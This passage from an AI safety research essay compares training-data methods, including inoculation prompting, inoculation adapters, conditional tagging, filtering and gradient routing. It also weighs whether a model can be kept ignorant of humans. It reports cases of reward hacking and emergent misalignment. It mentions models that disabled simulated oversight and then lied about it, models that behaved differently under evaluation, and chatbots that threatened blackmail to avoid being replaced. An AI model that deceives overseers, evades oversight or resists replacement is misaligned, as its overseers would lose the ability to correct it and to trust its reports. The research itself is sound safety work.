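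MacDiarmid and colleagues tested the models without the training prompt, so the reduction doesn't show whether a similar prompt would bring the misalignment back. Dubiński and colleagues give several reasons why triggers might be weaker in that setting than in their own experiments. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on answers it wrote under the prompt, so the prompt already accounts for them fairly well. Anthropic's models also reasoned in writing before answering, and that reasoning might itself provide an innocent explanation for the cheating. Reward hacking is also a milder fault than posing as Hitler, so it may be less strongly associated with evil.

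They tested the first two reasons by fine-tuning models to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt that asked for them. GPT-4.1 trained on its own wrong answers gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time under that prompt, compared with 21.6% when the wrong answers came from another model. It also no longer gave misaligned answers under similar or opposite prompts. But Qwen3-32B didn't benefit from training on its own answers. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate of misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt was 18.4% after training on another model's plain answers and 3.1% when the training data included written reasoning. Most of that drop may have come from the format, since the rate was 6.3% when the researchers deleted the reasoning but kept the markers around it.

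During reinforcement learning, a prompt that permits cheating can lead the model to try cheating more often, which gives it more cheating to learn from. Fine-tuning on fixed answers doesn't have this problem.

### An adapter in place of the prompt

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replaced the inoculation prompt with a LoRA adapter trained on data that showed only the unwanted trait. They froze this adapter, attached it to the model and trained a second adapter on data that showed both the wanted and the unwanted trait. Because the model already showed the unwanted trait with the first adapter attached, training put less pressure on the second to learn it. They then removed the first adapter and kept the second for use.

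Like the forget adapter of Ward and colleagues, the inoculation adapter is deleted after training. But the forget adapter learned from flagged attempts during the main training, while the inoculation adapter learns the trait beforehand from separate data, so nobody has to flag anything later. Adapters trained on text from an unrelated source suppressed the trait about as well as adapters trained on text matched to the task.

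The method can also handle traits that no prompt brings out. Riché and colleagues built three such cases:

- **A new ability:** the training answers were in French, written in a cipher. The first letter of each word moves 7 places along the alphabet, the second 8, the third 9 and so on, so that "chat" becomes "jpjd". The researchers wanted the model to learn to answer in French without learning the cipher.
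- **A refused behaviour:** the training answers contained hate speech in capital letters. The chat model refused to write hate speech, whatever the prompt.
- **A model that doesn't follow instructions:** a base model trained on flattering answers in capital letters followed system prompts unreliably.

Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods in these cases, while the adapters were among the best at suppressing the unwanted trait in all three.

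The adapters also left fewer unexpected triggers. After inoculation prompting, the unwanted trait returned under prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, shared its sentence structure or a key word, or mentioned the subject of the training data. The plain adapter added no triggers of these kinds in the three setups the researchers checked. Another model ran an automated search for prompts that made the adapter-trained models more harmful than the original and found none, which the researchers describe as weak evidence. They argue that a trigger is less likely because removing the adapter also removes the context that the model could have tied the trait to.

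The plain adapter provided this protection but preserved the wanted trait less well than inoculation prompting did. Two versions with gates, which learn when to weaken the frozen adapter, kept more of the wanted trait but left more triggers. Averaged over nine setups and five model families, the three versions offered better compromises than the other methods, but wide confidence intervals make the size of the advantage uncertain. An adapter trained on an irrelevant trait also suppressed both traits somewhat. The second adapter may therefore have partly learned to work only alongside the first, so some of the apparent suppression may be a side effect of removing the first.

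### A prompt has a meaning before training and a new token has none

Teaching a model a new control token with flagged text also changes the shared weights. The toy model of those weights illustrates how much this change could depend on how strongly the prompt or token elicits the trait before training. Suppose that a trait has a probability of 2% by default (a logit of −4) and that an inoculation prompt already raises it to 95% (a logit of 3). Training up to a logit of 4 under the prompt raises the default probability to only 3%. With a new token that has no effect at first, the same training raises the default probability to 50%.

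*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* tried to give a token its meaning before fine-tuning. The researchers first trained Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA base model, on 300 million tokens of synthetic documents about AI systems that behave badly in a special quarantine mode, named by a new token, and behave well everywhere else. They then fine-tuned the model on risky financial, medical and sports advice, with system prompts that put it in quarantine mode. When tested without the token, it gave risky advice 21% of the time and misbehaved on other tests 17% of the time. A control model that had the same system prompts but hadn't been trained on the documents did so 49% and 41% of the time. The token therefore gave no protection without a learned meaning, as with the meaningless string in Tan and colleagues' experiment.

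However, the boundary leaked. The researchers tested the model under ordinary English prompts that never contained the token.

| System prompt | Risky advice | Misbehaviour on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| An AI assistant | 21% | 17% |
| An AI assistant in sandbox mode | 38% | 27% |
| An AI assistant in simulation mode | 43% | 33% |
| An AI assistant in quarantine mode | 51% | 37% |

Before the fine-tuning on risky advice, all four prompts gave 0% and 2%, so the word "quarantine" undid nearly all of the protection. The researchers had chosen a new token partly because developers can stop a model from generating it, as Korbak and colleagues did with "bad". But once the token had a meaning, words with related meanings could take its place. Models trained with ordinary inoculation prompting also gave risky advice less often than models trained with this method, and did about as well on the other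 tests. The setup was also fragile. Adding documents beyond 300 million tokens made the results worse, and the settings tuned for the 120-billion-parameter model didn't work consistently at 30 billion.

A pretraining tag has more time to acquire a meaning than this token did, because it accompanies flagged text throughout training. But any text the classifier misses goes untagged, whereas an inoculation prompt is added to every example in the dataset.

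The two methods also act on models that know different amounts. GPT-4.1 could write a security hole before anyone fine-tuned it, so inoculation could change only how readily it did so and what character went with it. A model in pretraining may first learn about a subject from the tagged documents themselves. Among the inoculation experiments, the one with ciphered French comes closest to this situation, because the model didn't know the cipher beforehand. The adapters kept it from reliably using the cipher, but this is weak evidence about what it had learned, because even the model trained without inoculation barely learned the cipher. Its decoded French scored close to 0 after 5,000 examples and only a little above 0.2 after 50,000. Riché and colleagues also measured whether the models used the cipher, not how many further examples an inoculated model would need to learn it.

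## Whether a tagged model can be blind to humans

Riché and colleagues only needed their models not to write in the cipher, so they had no reason to measure exactly what the models had learned about it. Developers of a human-blind model care first about what it has learned about people, so a model that knows about people fails their goal even if it behaves well.

### The case for ignorance

Kumar and Garrabrant made a detailed case for such systems in 2019. In their main example, developers ask a very capable AI system to design the transit network of a new city. They test it on invented cities, and it returns sensible-looking designs with supporting arguments and figures. The developers then have to decide whether to trust it with the real city.

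Kumar and Garrabrant think developers should trust a system more if it found its designs without a model of human judgement. Suppose, using invented numbers, that inspectors would approve 1,000 out of a million possible designs, of which 100 are good and 900 have flaws the inspectors would miss. A system that picks designs by predicting the inspectors' approval will choose from those 1,000, so its design is good 10% of the time. Inspecting the design adds no information, because every design the system picks passes.

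A second system knows only about transport. Its test passes all 100 good designs and 1% of the bad ones, regardless of how they look. Only about 1% of the designs that pass are good, because there are so many bad ones. The inspectors then reject all but the 100 good designs and about 9 flawed ones, so a design that passes both tests is good 92% of the time. A system with both kinds of knowledge will do better or worse depending on how much its training rewarded approval.

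Kumar and Garrabrant call this an independent audit, and compare a system with a human model to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject. They concede that ignorance of humans doesn't fully remove the problem. If developers reject a flawed design, debug the system and try again, they gradually select for systems whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker, because it acts only between versions of the system.

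Their second argument is that if a bug makes a system pursue the wrong goal, its developers would prefer that goal to have nothing to do with people. A small-scale example occurred at OpenAI in 2019, when researchers were fine-tuning a language model on human ratings and a coding error flipped the sign of the reward. The researchers had told raters to score sexually explicit text very low, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else. A model with no information about what people dislike couldn't have failed in that way.

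A system with a psychological model of its overseers could also hide its activity or manipulate them more easily. *Thoughts on Human Models* claims that modelling people is "very close" to manipulating them. This is least convincing for narrow models, since a supermarket's forecast of ice-cream sales contains information about people but can't manipulate anyone. It is more plausible for oversight of very capable systems. An overseer looking inside a system could probably tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people more easily than harmless thoughts about people from manipulative ones.

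Kumar and Garrabrant add three smaller worries. Other actors could use threats to extract concessions from a system that cares about human values. A detailed simulation of a person might be able to suffer. And a system that predicts people might develop parts that pursue their own goals, though Kumar and Garrabrant think human models make this only slightly more likely.

Some of the behaviour they feared has since appeared in simple forms. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models in laboratory tests have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about doing so. Leading models are also starting to reliably use information about their own situation, which allows them to behave differently under evaluation. A model can do this only if it has some representation of evaluators and what they look for.

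Skladany argues for a narrower version of the proposal in *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*. He wants lawmakers to ban behavioural economics and neuroscience from training data, including research on framing effects and loss aversion, and calls such bans "datarails". His opening example is a set of Anthropic tests in which chatbots read in an executive's email that they were about to be replaced, and often threatened to reveal his affair. His ban wouldn't have prevented this, because a model can learn from novels and newspapers that people pay to keep affairs secret. Skladany concedes that AI might work out human weaknesses from the way people communicate, but argues that this is no reason to do nothing.

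### Why hiding the knowledge isn't enough

These arguments concern systems that might look for a way round a restriction meant to protect people. A system that writes long notes to itself could, accidentally or deliberately, write text that resembles flagged documents and so make itself more likely to produce flagged content. A system that could edit or fine-tune a copy of itself would need little training to recover the flagged knowledge.

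Later training could also bring the knowledge back without the system intending it. A tagged model later trained on human approval would be in much the same position as Berglund and colleagues' model, which found the hidden bonus for German because it had read about the Pangolin chatbot. The tagged model would already have a detailed account of what pleases and fools people, and the reward would favour using it.

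### The argument in four steps

1. A human-blind design requires that the weights hold no usable model of people.
2. Conditional training lowers the loss on text tagged "bad" by making the model better at predicting that text, which for text about people means learning about people.
3. The model's weights then hold what it has learned.
4. A tagged model therefore fails the requirement in step 1, however well it behaves after "good".

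Step 1 is the easiest to dispute. Kumar and Garrabrant state their concern in terms of mutual information, which here measures how much you could learn about human preferences from the system's knowledge. Mutual information can be small without being zero, so reducing it might have some value. But they also conclude that developers should either model humans very well or not at all, and should decide which early on.

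A defender of tagging could also define the system as the weights together with a permanent "good" token. On this definition, the system is blind if nothing it writes after "good" depends on knowledge of people. That could be enough for the independent audit, which depends on what influenced the design. It's a poor answer to the argument from bugs, because a bug might drop the token. The developers would also have to show that "good" works on every input the system receives, including text it wrote itself.

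Step 2 is a matter of degree. A small model might fit a rare label poorly, and a model can lower its loss somewhat by learning style and vocabulary alone. But text about people isn't rare. Most of Rathi and Radford's web pages contained some medical text, and pages that mention or address people are presumably more common. If 95% of the corpus carried the "bad" tag, that text would count for 19 times as much in the loss as everything else, and the model would spend most of its training on the subject the developers don't want it to learn. An untagged prompt would start with a 95% prior for that subject, compared with 2% in the earlier example.

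Experiments disagree about how far tagged knowledge carries over to untagged prompts, but step 3 doesn't depend on the answer. That transfer affects how easily the knowledge can be elicited. Even with no transfer, the model could still predict the flagged text when given the tag, and it could do that only by using what its weights contain.

Step 4 follows from the other three, and behavioural tests can't show that a tagged model is blind to humans. In *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs*, scasper (2023) makes the same point about fine-tuning, which corrects a model's outward behaviour and so has little tendency to make it forget. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) report that existing tests of unlearning miss knowledge that comes back when someone paraphrases a question or asks it indirectly.

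One possible workaround is to inspect a tagged model's activations and stop the model whenever it represents people. The STEM AI proposal also relies on this kind of inspection, but for a model that has little human knowledge to begin with. For a tagged model, inspection would be the main barrier and would have to work every time.

### Filtering out people

Filtering satisfies the argument's main condition, but it is much harder to apply to people than to weapons-related biology. If 950,000 of the 1,000,000 documents in the running example were about people in some way, a classifier with the same error rates would miss 19,000 of them and keep 48,750 of the others. About 28% of the filtered corpus would still be about people. To match the 0.04% that remained in the biology example, the classifier could miss only about 20 of the 950,000.

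Developers would probably do better with a whitelist. *Deep Forgetting and Unlearning for Safely Scoped LLMs* distinguishes whitelist from blacklist approaches to limiting a model. Filters and "bad" tags are both blacklists, because developers have to identify everything unwanted. STEM AI is closer to a whitelist, since its developers choose which scientific and mathematical problems to include.

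Even a whitelist of scientific writing would contain information about the people who wrote it. Textbook writers anticipate students' mistakes, and researchers thank colleagues and defend their choices to reviewers. Predicting the next line of a proof partly means predicting what a mathematician would think worth stating. Kumar and Garrabrant similarly argue that tasks contain information about humans, since a transit network has to suit its passengers and even an abstract puzzle contains some information about its designer. Physiology and epidemiology are directly about humans, so excluding them would remove a lot of useful science.

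Training on data other than ordinary text can reduce these traces. Kumar and Garrabrant expect an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual environment to be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. The protein models in the earlier filtering study learned from protein sequences, which contain no descriptions of human motives. Both approaches give up the many explanations in ordinary text, and so probably a lot of general ability.

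A model that starts out ignorant can also learn while in use, as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did from passages in their prompts. A human-blind system with a web browser could read about people, and one that talks to users sees examples of human behaviour. To keep it human-blind, its developers would have to restrict its inputs as well as its training data. They would also have to avoid training it on human feedback, especially feedback on its reasoning, since this would teach it how its overseers judge.

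### What a blind system would be worth

A model that is ignorant of people is at a serious disadvantage in most of the work that people want done. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that it's unclear how to specify a complicated task correctly without relying on a model of what the person meant. They also accept that modelling humans may be the best way to perform well on some tasks, and they don't claim their arguments are decisive.

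A system blind to humans couldn't recognise most harm either. If asked for a gas that spreads quickly through a building's ventilation, it would have no reason to refuse. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, starts from a similar concern but reaches the opposite conclusion. He proposes enclosing neural networks in a guardrail that can veto their outputs, and argues that the guardrail needs a model of the human social world because the harm an AI causes may be social as well as physical. His argument is theoretical, but it is hard to see how a guardrail without a model of people could predict, for instance, that a message would ruin someone's reputation.

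Worden's guardrail is separate from the system it controls, which allows a compromise. A system blind to humans could propose designs, and people or a second system with a model of humans could check them. The second system would have the risks that the first avoids, but its developers could limit it to approving or rejecting proposals.

Commenters on scasper's post worried that a model trained on no examples of manipulation would be easy to manipulate. One, Roger Dearnaley, hoped that developers could make models honest but still able to notice when a user is lying, as in jailbreaks that invoke a dead grandmother. He recommended conditional training because it shows the model both good and bad behaviour with labels, and said that Korbak's paper showed pretty conclusively that it beats filtering. But Korbak and colleagues didn't test what their models knew. Their results support tagging for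 a developer who wants a model that knows about bad behaviour and still behaves well, but they don't show whether a tagged model can be ignorant.

Developers also couldn't use STEM AI for research on aligning later AI systems with human wishes, because that work requires thinking about humans. It might instead speed up other technology, including the technology for building more dangerous AI. In its favour, problems such as protein folding are valuable and can be posed with little reference to people.

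Other researchers try to remove the motive for deception and leave the knowledge in place. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes a system that estimates probabilities and generates hypotheses but has no goals of its own. Its training data attributes claims to their sources, so that "Newton has an apple" is distinguished from "Newton said he had an apple". This tagging has the opposite aim to blindness, because a system that separates truth from testimony needs some idea of speakers who can be wrong. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that the constraints that make such a predictor accurate also penalize coordinated deception. If this is right, a developer could get much of the protection of blindness without removing the system's knowledge of humans, provided the system really has no goals.

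### Routing and then deleting

Tagging fails this condition, but gradient routing could in principle meet it, because developers delete the weights that learned from flagged text. After deletion, the model should have about as little knowledge of the flagged subject as a model trained on data filtered with the same flags, and perhaps less.

Absorption may have an advantage over filtering in dealing with the traces that authors leave in scientific prose. While the model trains on an ordinary physics paper, the weights reserved for people are switched on and may already predict the human side of the text, such as the apologies and the appeals to reviewers. Absorption could then keep some of it out of the remaining weights, which filtering can't do. Nobody has tested absorption on anything as diffuse as human psychology. The advantage is also limited because some text has to train the remaining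 weights with the reserved ones switched off, and if that text is scientific prose, it contains the same traces.

Shilov and colleagues reserved under 2% of one small model's weights for Spanish. The part reserved for knowledge about people would also have to be far larger, because it would hold most of what a web corpus teaches. The part left after deletion would have trained mainly on the remaining few percent of text. Training both parts would take much more computation than training a scientific model on its own, which would be hard to justify unless the developers also wanted the complete model. They might want it as the checker in the compromise above, but the two versions would share weights and could therefore share mistakes, which would make the check less independent.

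### Choosing a treatment by goal

| Goal | Most suitable treatment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A hosted chatbot that stays civil and understands abuse | Tagging, with "good" before every prompt | It keeps the examples the model needs to recognise abuse |
| A model that can read certain text but gets no practice writing it | Loss masking | The model learns from the text as context only |
| A public model without dangerous technical knowledge | Filtering | Anyone who has the weights can undo a behavioural restriction |
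| A full version for vetted users and a reduced version for the public | Gradient routing, with deletion before public release | One training run produces both |
| Fine-tuning data that mixes a useful skill with a bad trait | Inoculation prompting | Filtering would remove the skill too |
| A human-blind system | A whitelist of training sources, possibly with routing | The knowledge has to be missing |

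Tagging is the better choice wherever developers control the model's inputs and want it to understand what it avoids. Dearnaley calls this control switchable scoping, because developers can turn a category of behaviour on or off for each request. This is convenient for a moderation service, which might need the model to generate examples of abuse in some requests and stay polite with customers in others, but a human-blind design has to work without such a switch.

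Developers could also filter the worst text and tag the rest. In the running example, suppose 2,000 of the 20,000 flagged documents give working instructions and the other 18,000 only discuss the subject. Developers could delete the first group and tag the second. A user who got past the "good" tag would then reach only the milder material, and the model could still recognise a dangerous request. Maini and colleagues used a similar division when they rewrote moderately unsafe documents and turned the most unsafe ones into refusals.

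To delete the most dangerous documents and tag the rest, developers need a classifier that measures severity. Toxicity scores usually don't, so deleting the highest-scoring documents would remove the most obvious cases, which may be the least dangerous. It may be better to use scasper's distinction between facts and tendencies, deleting documents that contain specific dangerous facts and tagging those that show rudeness or dishonesty.

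The tagged documents could make the deleted ones easier to reconstruct, as the permitted sentences did in Li, Tang and colleagues' invented world of drugs. The 18,000 documents would supply the vocabulary and background for the missing instructions, so relearning would probably take less text than after complete filtering. Nobody appears to have measured how much less. A company that keeps its weights private could reasonably accept that risk. Developers of an open-weight model would have to delete more of the surrounding subject, and to make a model blind to humans they would have to delete so much that almost nothing would be left to tag.
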